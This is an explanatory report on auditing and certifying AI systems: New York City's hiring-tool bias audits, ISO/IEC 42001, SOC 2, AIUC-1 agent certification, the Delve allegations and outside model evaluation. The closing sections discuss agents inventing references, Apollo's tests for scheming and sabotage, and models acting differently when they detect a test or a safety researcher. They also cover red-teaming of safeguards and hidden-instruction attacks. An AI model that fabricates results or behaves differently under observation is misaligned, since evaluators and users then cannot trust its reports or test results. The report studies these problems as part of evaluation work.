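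An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores instead of the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants and 150 of them are men, women are selected at one-third of the men's rate.

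Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits and would gain from more elaborate requirements, but their objection is correct. The simplest remedy costs little. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can calculate a second ratio at that point, which the rule allows because the calculations it requires are only a minimum.

### When several employers pool their data

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Many employers have too few records, so the rule lets an auditor combine those of several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This suits vendors, which can commission one audit for many customers, but the result may not describe any of them:

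| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 540 of 1,200 | 520 of 1,200 | 0.96 |

Employer B may post the ratio of 0.96 on its website. The arithmetic is right and the auditor has followed the rule, but the figure would badly mislead a woman applying to B. B's own ratio is imprecise because the tool selected only 60 people there, and this imprecision is the reason for pooling. Even so, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.82, well below 0.96. An honest report for B would give both ratios and explain the difference.

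Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose employer C has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group, while employer D, which is filling more demanding jobs, has 100 men and 900 women and selects a tenth of each. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but together they select 46 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women, a ratio of about 0.30. The department does not require pooled data to come from similar jobs, so auditors can combine employers like C and D.

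Data can also be missing or selective. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it from names or other information. The summary has to include the number of people in the unknown category, but the ratios exclude them. Employers may limit the records to one region or period if the audit includes the reason. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data instead. The department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from.

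Similar difficulties arose when Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, built software to automate compliance with the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list issues that lawmakers elsewhere should handle better, including data requirements, data reliability, the choice of demographic groups, impact ratios and other metrics. Their support for more audit laws is unsurprising, since they lead a business that profits from them, but their criticism of New York City's law is more telling because they had already built a product around it.

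### What 391 employers had posted

*Null Compliance* examined what an applicant would find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

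After checking the findings, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Many of the students' searches failed even after they clicked through more than 15 pages. They sometimes found the documents in a page footer or among privacy notices and pay reports.

An employer without a report may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, use one but give it too little weight to come under the law, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. An outsider can't tell which. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers, so the study does not support the conclusion that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

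The researchers asked Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, to email the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Another employer in the study had posted an audit report with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

#### Why the published ratios look so good

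Only 13 of the 18 reports were different, because some employers had posted the same report from a shared vendor. These 13 gave 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.80. Hiring tools may be less fair than these ratios suggest. *Null Compliance* reports that people in the audit trade, whom Groves and others interviewed for a companion study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths guideline. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

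The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about tools and the other is about individual ratios. An auditor may say that a tool violates the guideline if the ratio for a single group falls below 0.80. The 13 reports have about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ones could all come from one report or from nine different ones. But selective publication probably explains part of the gap. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have had an innocent reason, such as having stopped using the tool.

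An employer has a motive to keep a bad result private. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination or lead the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate. An employer that doesn't publish it risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, and only if the city finds out. A lawyer might well consider the fine the smaller risk. The interviews are second-hand evidence about unnamed clients, but the behavior they describe is what one would expect from companies in this position.

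### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because an applicant who has never received a notice may not know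 there is anything to complain about.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, using lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Department staff had not used their formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

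These 17 are only potential violations, and one company could account for several. They come from employers that had at least posted something. The review could not identify employers that never commissioned a required audit or that kept a bad one private. It therefore shows that the city missed faults in public documents, but not how common violations are across the city.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, more thorough reviews of bias audits and checks that employers renew them every year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so its claim that violations are not widespread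 is hard to credit. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations in the report.

### Enforcement since the audit

For most of 2026 there was little public sign of change. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers not to assume that quiet enforcement meant low risk.

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI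 relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

This makes hiring audits a plausible target, but law firms that warn of a crackdown also sell help preparing for one. The department has been more specific about prices and subscriptions than about bias audits. A better sign of change would be a published penalty for using a hiring tool without an audit, or a decision by the department to look for violations itself, which it refused to do in 2025.

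### The law's faults and the auditors' faults

Most of the problems come from the law and the rule. Even a skilled auditor cannot make an employer admit that the law covers its software, or make it publish a result that its lawyers want to keep private. The city keeps no central register of audits, so finding the reports takes a research project. The required groups are limited to sex, race and ethnicity, so the ratios would not show the age gap that an adviser might find in the CV company's tool.

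*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule also leaves open whether the auditor should examine the software alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. If the CV tool shortlists men and women equally but recruiters then reject most of the women, an audit of the tool alone will not detect the disparity. The rule also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the software. Employers usually rent these tools, so an auditor they hire may depend on the vendor for both the data and an explanation of how the tool works.

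There is less evidence against the auditors. The Comptroller's findings on independence and methods are the most serious, though it's unclear how many an investigation would confirm. *Null Compliance* also found that none of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, and that Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race. An auditor that pools data from dissimilar employers without a warning, or gives a ratio from a tiny sample with no margin of error, has done poor work even if the rule allows it.

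Some auditors have tried to go beyond the ratios the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out audits under the law, adds criteria for the company's governance and risk assessment. It argues that calculations alone cannot capture the effects of bias or prevent discrimination. An audit with these additions would be more useful, but an employer can comply with a cheaper one that contains only the ratios. Since the law has no pass mark and few applicants read the reports, employers have little reason to pay for the better audit.

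Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, borrows from New York's, but Cunningham and Witt explain that it requires notices to applicants and employees and no bias audit. It also allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they hear discrimination claims. An employer that tests its software and fixes the problems it finds could therefore use the results in its defence, whereas an employer in New York may see a published audit mainly as evidence for plaintiffs. But the Connecticut law does not require employers to test their software, or to show applicants the results if they do.

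## Certifying a company's procedures and controls

Certifiers mostly examine how a company makes and records its decisions about AI, and they may never run its software. New York's bias auditors, by contrast, calculate how a hiring tool treats different groups and hardly look at the company behind it.

The best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. It applies to a company's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews the company uses to manage its AI.

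### The ISO/IEC 42001 cycle

A company begins by writing a scope statement, which sets out the activities the certificate will cover and the company's role in each. The CV-screening company, for example, makes its ranking software but only uses the language model inside it. It could leave its website chatbot out of the scope, so a customer should read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

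The company then assesses the risks of its AI and its effects on people, and writes its procedures. It also has to justify including or omitting each of the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, as the reference guide *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026) explains. It records these decisions in a document called the statement of applicability.

An accredited certifier, one whose competence an official body has recognised, audits the company in two stages. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, describes them from the point of view of her employer, Schellman. In stage 1, which takes one or two days, the auditor reads the scope statement, policies, risk assessment methods and statement of applicability, and meets the people in charge. The auditor tells the company about any "areas of concern", which it can fix before stage 2, usually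 four to twelve weeks later. If more than six months pass between the stages, the auditor may have to repeat stage 1.

Stage 2 takes three to nine days, or longer at a large company. The auditor now looks for evidence that people follow the procedures. The standard requires a new impact assessment when a company plans a significant change to an AI system, so at the CV company she might ask for the log of the past year's 22 software releases and choose six to check. Five have an impact assessment dated before the release. The sixth replaced the rented language model with a newer one, and its assessment is dated nine days after the release.

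This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor writes down the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. The company corrects the immediate problem by reviewing the late assessment properly. It also has to find the cause and prevent a repeat. The cause might be that engineers can publish a release without attaching the form. Under the rules for certifiers, the company must fix a major nonconformity, one that casts doubt on the whole system, before it gets a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough. The auditor may also suggest improvements, which the company is free to ignore.

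The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* accompany a separate set of AI controls. They tell auditors to check what supplier contracts require, whether internal audits explicitly cover AI, and how the company resolves violations such as misuse of data.

The audit team recommends a decision to the certifier, which issues a certificate valid for three years. An auditor returns every year for a surveillance audit. The surveillance audit takes two to five days or more and often covers only a sample of the controls, whereas the first audit covers all those in scope. At our company, she would probably pick some releases made since the nonconformity. In the third year, the company must have a renewal audit, and the cycle starts again.

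### A sound procedure and a faulty tool

The auditor in this example has checked when the company assessed its new language model, but not whether the model ranks people fairly. A company can follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that works badly for some people.

Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants over 50, but only one in fifty of the other qualified applicants. The company's policy allows a wrongful rejection rate of up to 3 per cent. Applicants over 50 make up a tenth of the qualified applicants, so the overall rate is:

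0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Suppose a company's hiring tool is five times as likely to wrongly reject qualified applicants over 50 as younger ones. Every month, an engineer calculates the rate of wrongful rejections, a manager signs the result and a committee discusses it. If an auditor samples six months of these records and finds them all in order, the company deserves its certificate, because the auditor is certifying that it follows its procedures.

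ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider effects on groups of people, so a good auditor might notice that the impact assessment never mentions age. But if the company had considered age and accepted the difference in error rates, she would have little to object to, because the standard sets no maximum error rate for any group.

The certificate still gives a customer evidence that the company knows which AI systems it has, records their errors and has put somebody in charge of dealing with them. Interviews by Schiff and colleagues suggest that not every company can show that much.

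### SOC 2 reports

Some accounting firms now issue AI certificates as well. In July 2026, the American firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify companies on an international AI governance standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Accountants have a much larger business in SOC 2 reports, which business customers often demand before they let a software supplier handle their data.

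SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. Certified public accountants (CPAs) write SOC reports under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). It contains the accountant's opinion and a description of the controls, and is meant for customers who know enough to interpret it.

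For a Type 1 report, the accountant checks whether controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, she also checks whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the CV company says that it cancels a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant reads the procedure and confirms that it exists. For a Type 2 report, she might take 15 of the 40 people who left between January and June and compare each one's last day with the date the account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, she lists both as exceptions in the report, even if she concludes that other controls made up for them.

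A Type 2 report is therefore better evidence, but it mostly concerns how the company protects its systems and data. An accountant could find that every account was closed on time without learning anything about how the tool treats people over 50.

The AICPA proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists new points on:

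- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- manipulation of prompts and poisoning of data
- management of training data
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- risks from automated decisions.

Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to work that starts on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may adopt them earlier. The AI items are "points of focus", which help an accountant judge whether a company meets a criterion, and a company can meet the criterion without satisfying every one. A future SOC 2 report could therefore contain little about AI, and readers will still have to look up which controls the accountant tested.

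### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1, a newer certification, includes tests of the AI system itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by planning steps and using other software. The CV tool would become an agent if it also emailed applicants and booked interviews by itself. A faulty agent can do more damage than a tool that only produces a faulty ranking, because the agent acts before anybody has read its output.

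AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with certification. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. For example, companies must log what their AI agents do and tell users that they are dealing with a machine, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. For some risks to society, such as help with cyberattacks, a company may "implement or document" guardrails, which leaves room for it to satisfy the auditor with paperwork. For this reason, Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises customers to find out what testing supports the safety and society controls.

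Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, sets out the process, which takes most companies four to eight weeks. After the company has chosen which agents to certify:

1. AIUC staff compare the company's policies, safeguards and tests with the requirements.
2. They help the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with hostile prompts and other attacks, looking for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools.
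4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the company conforms.

AIUC then issues the certificate. Schellman, where Sigman works, was the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor. BSI offers the same audit of controls as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor also has to inspect the agent's code, settings and logs. The audit is yearly, but AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

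| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages AI | Controls over systems and customers' data | Chosen AI agents and the controls around them |
| Author of the criteria | International standards bodies | AICPA | AIUC |
| Examiner | Accredited certifier | CPA firm | AIUC for tests; an auditor accredited by AIUC for controls |
| Result | Three-year certificate | Opinion for one date or a period | Certificate backed by a yearly audit |
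| Testing of AI outputs by the examiner | Not required | Not required | At least quarterly |

The tests are a real improvement on reading procedures. Thousands of simulated attacks should show fairly well whether the CV tool obeys instructions hidden in an application. But the testers would find the age gap only if they also compared the tool's errors for older and younger applicants. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so a company can decide which of its products count as agents and which to certify.

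The second and third steps create a self-review problem because the company that helps a client prepare for a test also runs it and issues the certificate. An accredited certifier of management systems could not do this. The outside auditor reduces the problem for the documents and controls, but AIUC also accredits the auditor.

Established firms have sought certification despite these objections. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI product certified. The finance software company BlackLine followed in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

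In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA launched what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The combination is sensible because SOC 2 covers the systems an agent runs on and AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves. Only CPAs can sign a SOC 2 report, so the joint offering also brings work to the AICPA's members. Their part of the review is more independent than tests run by the company that wrote the requirements.

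### Why an insurer might test well

AIUC's founders answer the charge of self-interest by pointing out that the company also sells insurance for AI agents, so it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies a dangerous one. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that insurance, provided through the Lloyd's of London market, gives the tester "skin in the game". Investors seem to find the business plausible, as AIUC has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

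In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges $60,000 a year for a policy that pays $5 million on every claim. Careful testing leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of a claim each year, which costs the insurer $25,000 a year on average. Careless testing lets through worse agents, which raises the chance to 2 per cent and the average cost to $100,000, more than the premium. The insurer would therefore be willing to spend another $20,000 on careful tests. An auditor who sells only a report could save that $20,000 by testing carelessly, and would bear none of the loss unless someone sued.

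An insurer also learns from claims. If several customers lose money because an agent sent payments to the wrong account, the insurer can add that case to its tests and raise the premium for agents that fail them. This works best for losses that are frequent, easy to measure and covered by the policy.

It works badly for rare catastrophes. Neely, a consultant, repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. The insurer in our example, with its limit of $5 million, would pay 2.5 per cent of that. If the accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, preventing it would be worth $200,000 a year to everyone affected but only $5,000 to the insurer. The insurer might also go years without a claim to learn from. Because many agents run on the same few language models, one flaw could produce hundreds of claims in the same week and bankrupt the insurer.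 Its owners would lose their investment but would not pay for the rest of the damage.

An insurer has no financial reason to test for harms that its policy excludes. If AIUC's policy for the CV company excluded discrimination claims, AIUC would save nothing by finding the age gap. Neely tells executives to ask who insures an agent and what the policy excludes. People who rely on a certificate should ask too, because they may never see the policy.

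People outside the contract have some protection if the policy covers legal liability, since the insurer pays when they sue and win. But a 55-year-old whose application the tool rejects will rarely know why and will probably never sue, in which case the insurer pays nothing for the harm to her.

Selling both certificates and insurance also creates a conflict of interest. AIUC earns money from certification, and a stricter standard means fewer certified companies and perhaps fewer insured ones. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of insurance losses gives AIUC a reason to keep the standard strict, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself and how much other insurers at Lloyd's pay. The incentive is absent when a company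 gets the certificate without buying a policy.

Better evidence would come from insurers that earn nothing from AIUC-1. If they charged lower premiums for certified agents after several years of claims, customers would have good reason to think that the certificate predicts fewer losses, at least of the kinds the policies cover.

### How cheap certification degrades

Many companies buy a SOC 2 report because a customer's purchasing department asks for one, and that department may only check that the report exists. A company can then win the same contract with a superficial examination, which costs less than a thorough one and produces fewer unwelcome findings. The same problem may arise with newer certificates if they become popular.

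Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2. The tools help accountants, who can draw data directly from a client's systems instead of sorting through screenshots. But some vendors promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Most vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign a report, so they pass clients to accounting firms, often small ones. Some of their advertising suggests thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports of one cheap kind would be the same except for the client's logo.

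The AICPA publishes the magazine, and the accountants it quotes lose business to these rivals. So does KPMG, which complains in *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* about newcomers offering large discounts. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain, which is fair for a small company with simple systems. A low price does not prove that an accountant did poor work, but it limits the hours she can spend, and a short examination is more likely to consist of asking managers whether a control works and writing down the answer.

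The vendor can also put pressure on the accountant. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes contracts in which a vendor sets the deadline, fixes the accountant's fee as part of a package, or charges her for access to the evidence. An accountant who gets most of her clients from one vendor has a strong reason to please it, and may care more about that than about pleasing the company she examines. A customer reading the report would have no way of knowing this.

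In May 2026, the AICPA told the accountants who review each other's firms to look for these problems. It warned that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm seems to issue reports too quickly, reviewers may need to compare about five of them and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that are identical because nobody adapted them to the client do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

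Dattani thinks AIUC-1 can avoid this decline because an agent either withstands thousands of attacks or doesn't, which makes the tests harder to fake than a policy document. But somebody still has to choose the attacks and the pass mark, and the auditors who examine the documents will compete for clients just as SOC 2 accountants do.

### The allegations against Delve

The most serious recent accusations of this kind concern Delve, an American start-up that sold AI software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, two students who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2023. By 2025, investors valued it at $300 million, and it later said it had more than 1,000 customers.

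On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for a former client of Delve, accused the company of faking compliance. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., DeepDelver alleged that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and sent clients to audit firms that approved reports without checking them properly. DeepDelver also said that hundreds of SOC 2 reports, leaked the previous December, were nearly identical.

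Delve denied this, saying that it did not issue the reports, that independent auditors were responsible for their opinions, and that clients could choose their auditor. It described the supposedly invented evidence as templates that clients had to review and change. In April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve and Y Combinator, the investor that had helped launch it, parted ways. Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during the company's rapid growth and offered clients free repeat audits from a new group of auditors, the Indian site Infinity Compliance reported.

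None of this establishes fraud. The main accuser is anonymous, and Sherry notes speculation that the accuser is linked to a competitor. Kaushik apologized but did not admit that Delve had invented evidence. Shared templates would explain why many reports describe controls in the same words, though they would not explain identical test results from companies with different systems.

The most useful independent evidence comes from a client, the dictation company Wispr Flow, which reviewed its own security after the accusations and found gaps "between policy and implementation". The gaps show why a client shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that its controls work. They don't show that Wispr Flow's report was false, since many companies with honest auditors would find some too. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if such reports are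 flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

A customer would have struggled to notice the alleged pattern, because suppliers share their SOC 2 reports confidentially and one at a time. Delve's clients could compare hundreds of reports only because someone had leaked them.

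## Testing models with outside evaluators

A customer who doubts a supplier's paperwork can have the AI system itself tested. A small group of outside evaluators tests systems for the largest AI developers. They used to work mostly from their own offices, often on a model that was nearly ready for release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some evaluators desks at the companies' offices.

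### From a worry to a report

Suppose the developer that supplies the CV company's language model is about to release a version that can work as an agent. An employer could tell the agent to email the referees of 40 applicants and summarise their replies. The developer brings in an outside evaluator to find out whether the agent will invent a reference when a referee doesn't answer.

There is no agreed answer to whether the agent is honest, so she first decides to count how often it reports a reference that nobody gave.

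Then she writes the tasks. In 300 of them, a referee never replies, which gives the agent a chance to cheat. In another 100, every referee replies. She includes these as a check, since an agent that also garbles genuine references is probably incompetent rather than dishonest. She also varies the wording, because it can affect the results. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI systems admit to being machines, the phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 per cent. She doesn't show the developer the tasks, so that nobody can tune the model to them.

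The two sides also agree on which version she will test and whether the developer's filters will be on. She asks for the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. This can help her tell whether an agent mistook an automatic reply for a reference or planned to make up a reference. Developers have started to share it. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

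She builds a simulated email system, so that no real referee gets a message, and starts each task with a fresh copy of the agent. A trial run on 20 tasks should reveal any that are broken. She records the model version, the settings and everything the agent does.

Scoring 300 long transcripts by hand would take weeks, so the evaluator has another model judge them and checks a random sample herself. The sample has to include transcripts the judge passed, because rereading only the reported failures would reveal false alarms but not the failures the judge missed.

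The developer then comments on a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving it a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Publishing what changed is one way to keep the developer's comments honest. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in early 2026, Anthropic planned revisions in response, and METR (2026) released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that would only embarrass the developer.

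In her report, the evaluator gives the version tested, the dates, the kinds of task, the number of failures and anything the developer refused to provide. The agent did well, never inventing a reference in 300 tasks.

### Capability, behaviour and attack

The references test is a behaviour test, which measures how often a model does something when it has the choice. Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are also behaviour tests. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists their subjects as strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal. Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

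A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of the model's ability at tasks such as hacking and planning laboratory work. A high score is firm evidence that a model has a capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since someone with better prompts or tools might get more out of the model.

In red teaming, testers search for the worst thing they can make the system do. One success proves that a weakness exists and can show that a claim of safety is false, but red teaming can't measure how often the system fails in normal use. If a team breaks a safeguard on its fortieth attempt, that doesn't mean the safeguard fails one time in 40, because the team learned from its earlier attempts and ordinary users aren't trying to break anything.

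An auditor can use any of these results as evidence. Suppose the developer has promised in its published safety framework that its agents will invent results in fewer than 2 per cent of tasks. An auditor could rely on the references test if it covered the released version, the evaluator chose the tasks, and her records were good enough for the auditor to repeat a sample. The auditor's conclusion would still cover only that promise. A clean result would not show, for example, who could have stopped the release if the agent had failed.

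### What 300 clean tests are worth

Zero failures in 300 tests does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, each test has a probability of 1 − p of passing, and 300 independent tests all pass with a probability of (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this bound.

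| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives the most failures that are plausible given the test results, and the true number may be far lower or even zero. But small test sets can miss real problems. An agent that invents a reference once in every 1,000 tasks would get through 300 tests without a failure about 74 per cent of the time, but through 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time. One failure in 3,000 tests is a better result than none in 300, because its upper bound, about 0.16 per cent, is lower.

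The 1 per cent bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, she has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes accurate scoring. If the model used to score the transcripts misses one failure in five, the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

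Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. Imagine that all 3,000 tests involve short tasks with a few referees, and that these make up 90 per cent of what customers ask for. The other 10 per cent are long tasks with hundreds of referees, where the agent loses track and invents a reference one time in five. Its overall failure rate is:

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2%

At a million uses a day, a 2 percent failure rate means 20,000 failures, although the table suggests that 3,000 tests without a failure rule out more than 1,000. Running three million more short tasks would lower the bound without making it more accurate. The evaluator would do better to draw her tasks from what customers ask the agent to do, although she may need the developer's usage records to find that out.

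### When the model responds to who is asking

A test can also differ from real use because of who runs it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit research lab Transluce, gave Claude models identical tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers. The others were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The models saw each user's name, email address and occupation, which were irrelevant to the tasks.

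The identity still made a difference. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded other answers slightly more harshly. Some individuals had much larger effects. One safety researcher's name lowered Claude's confidence by 5 points and made it less suspicious of borderline requests. The same name lowered the confidence stated by 22 of 24 models from six families.

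Evaluators can't count on a model's chain of thought to show what is changing its behaviour. The behaviour of the latest GPT and Claude models shifted, but they mentioned the user's identity or the possibility of a test in fewer than 3 per cent of their reasoning traces. Models also react to signs of a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that a study by Apollo Research and the training programme MATS found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

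A shift of about one percentage point hardly matters when a model fails a test a third of the time, but it could matter a great deal when an evaluator claims a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured stated confidence and marks rather than harmful failures, so nobody knows yet whether rare failures shift by as much. They say the behaviour is not obviously harmful so far. Still, an evaluator who logs in with a safety organisation's email address may see slightly different behaviour from the model than customers do. To check, she could repeat part of her test set under ordinary customers' names and compare the results.

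Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in Scientific American in September 2026, reports both this proposal and an objection from Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right about different risks. Records of real use are the best guide to how often known failures happen, but evaluators have to stage situations that have not yet occurred.

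### METR's investigation at OpenAI

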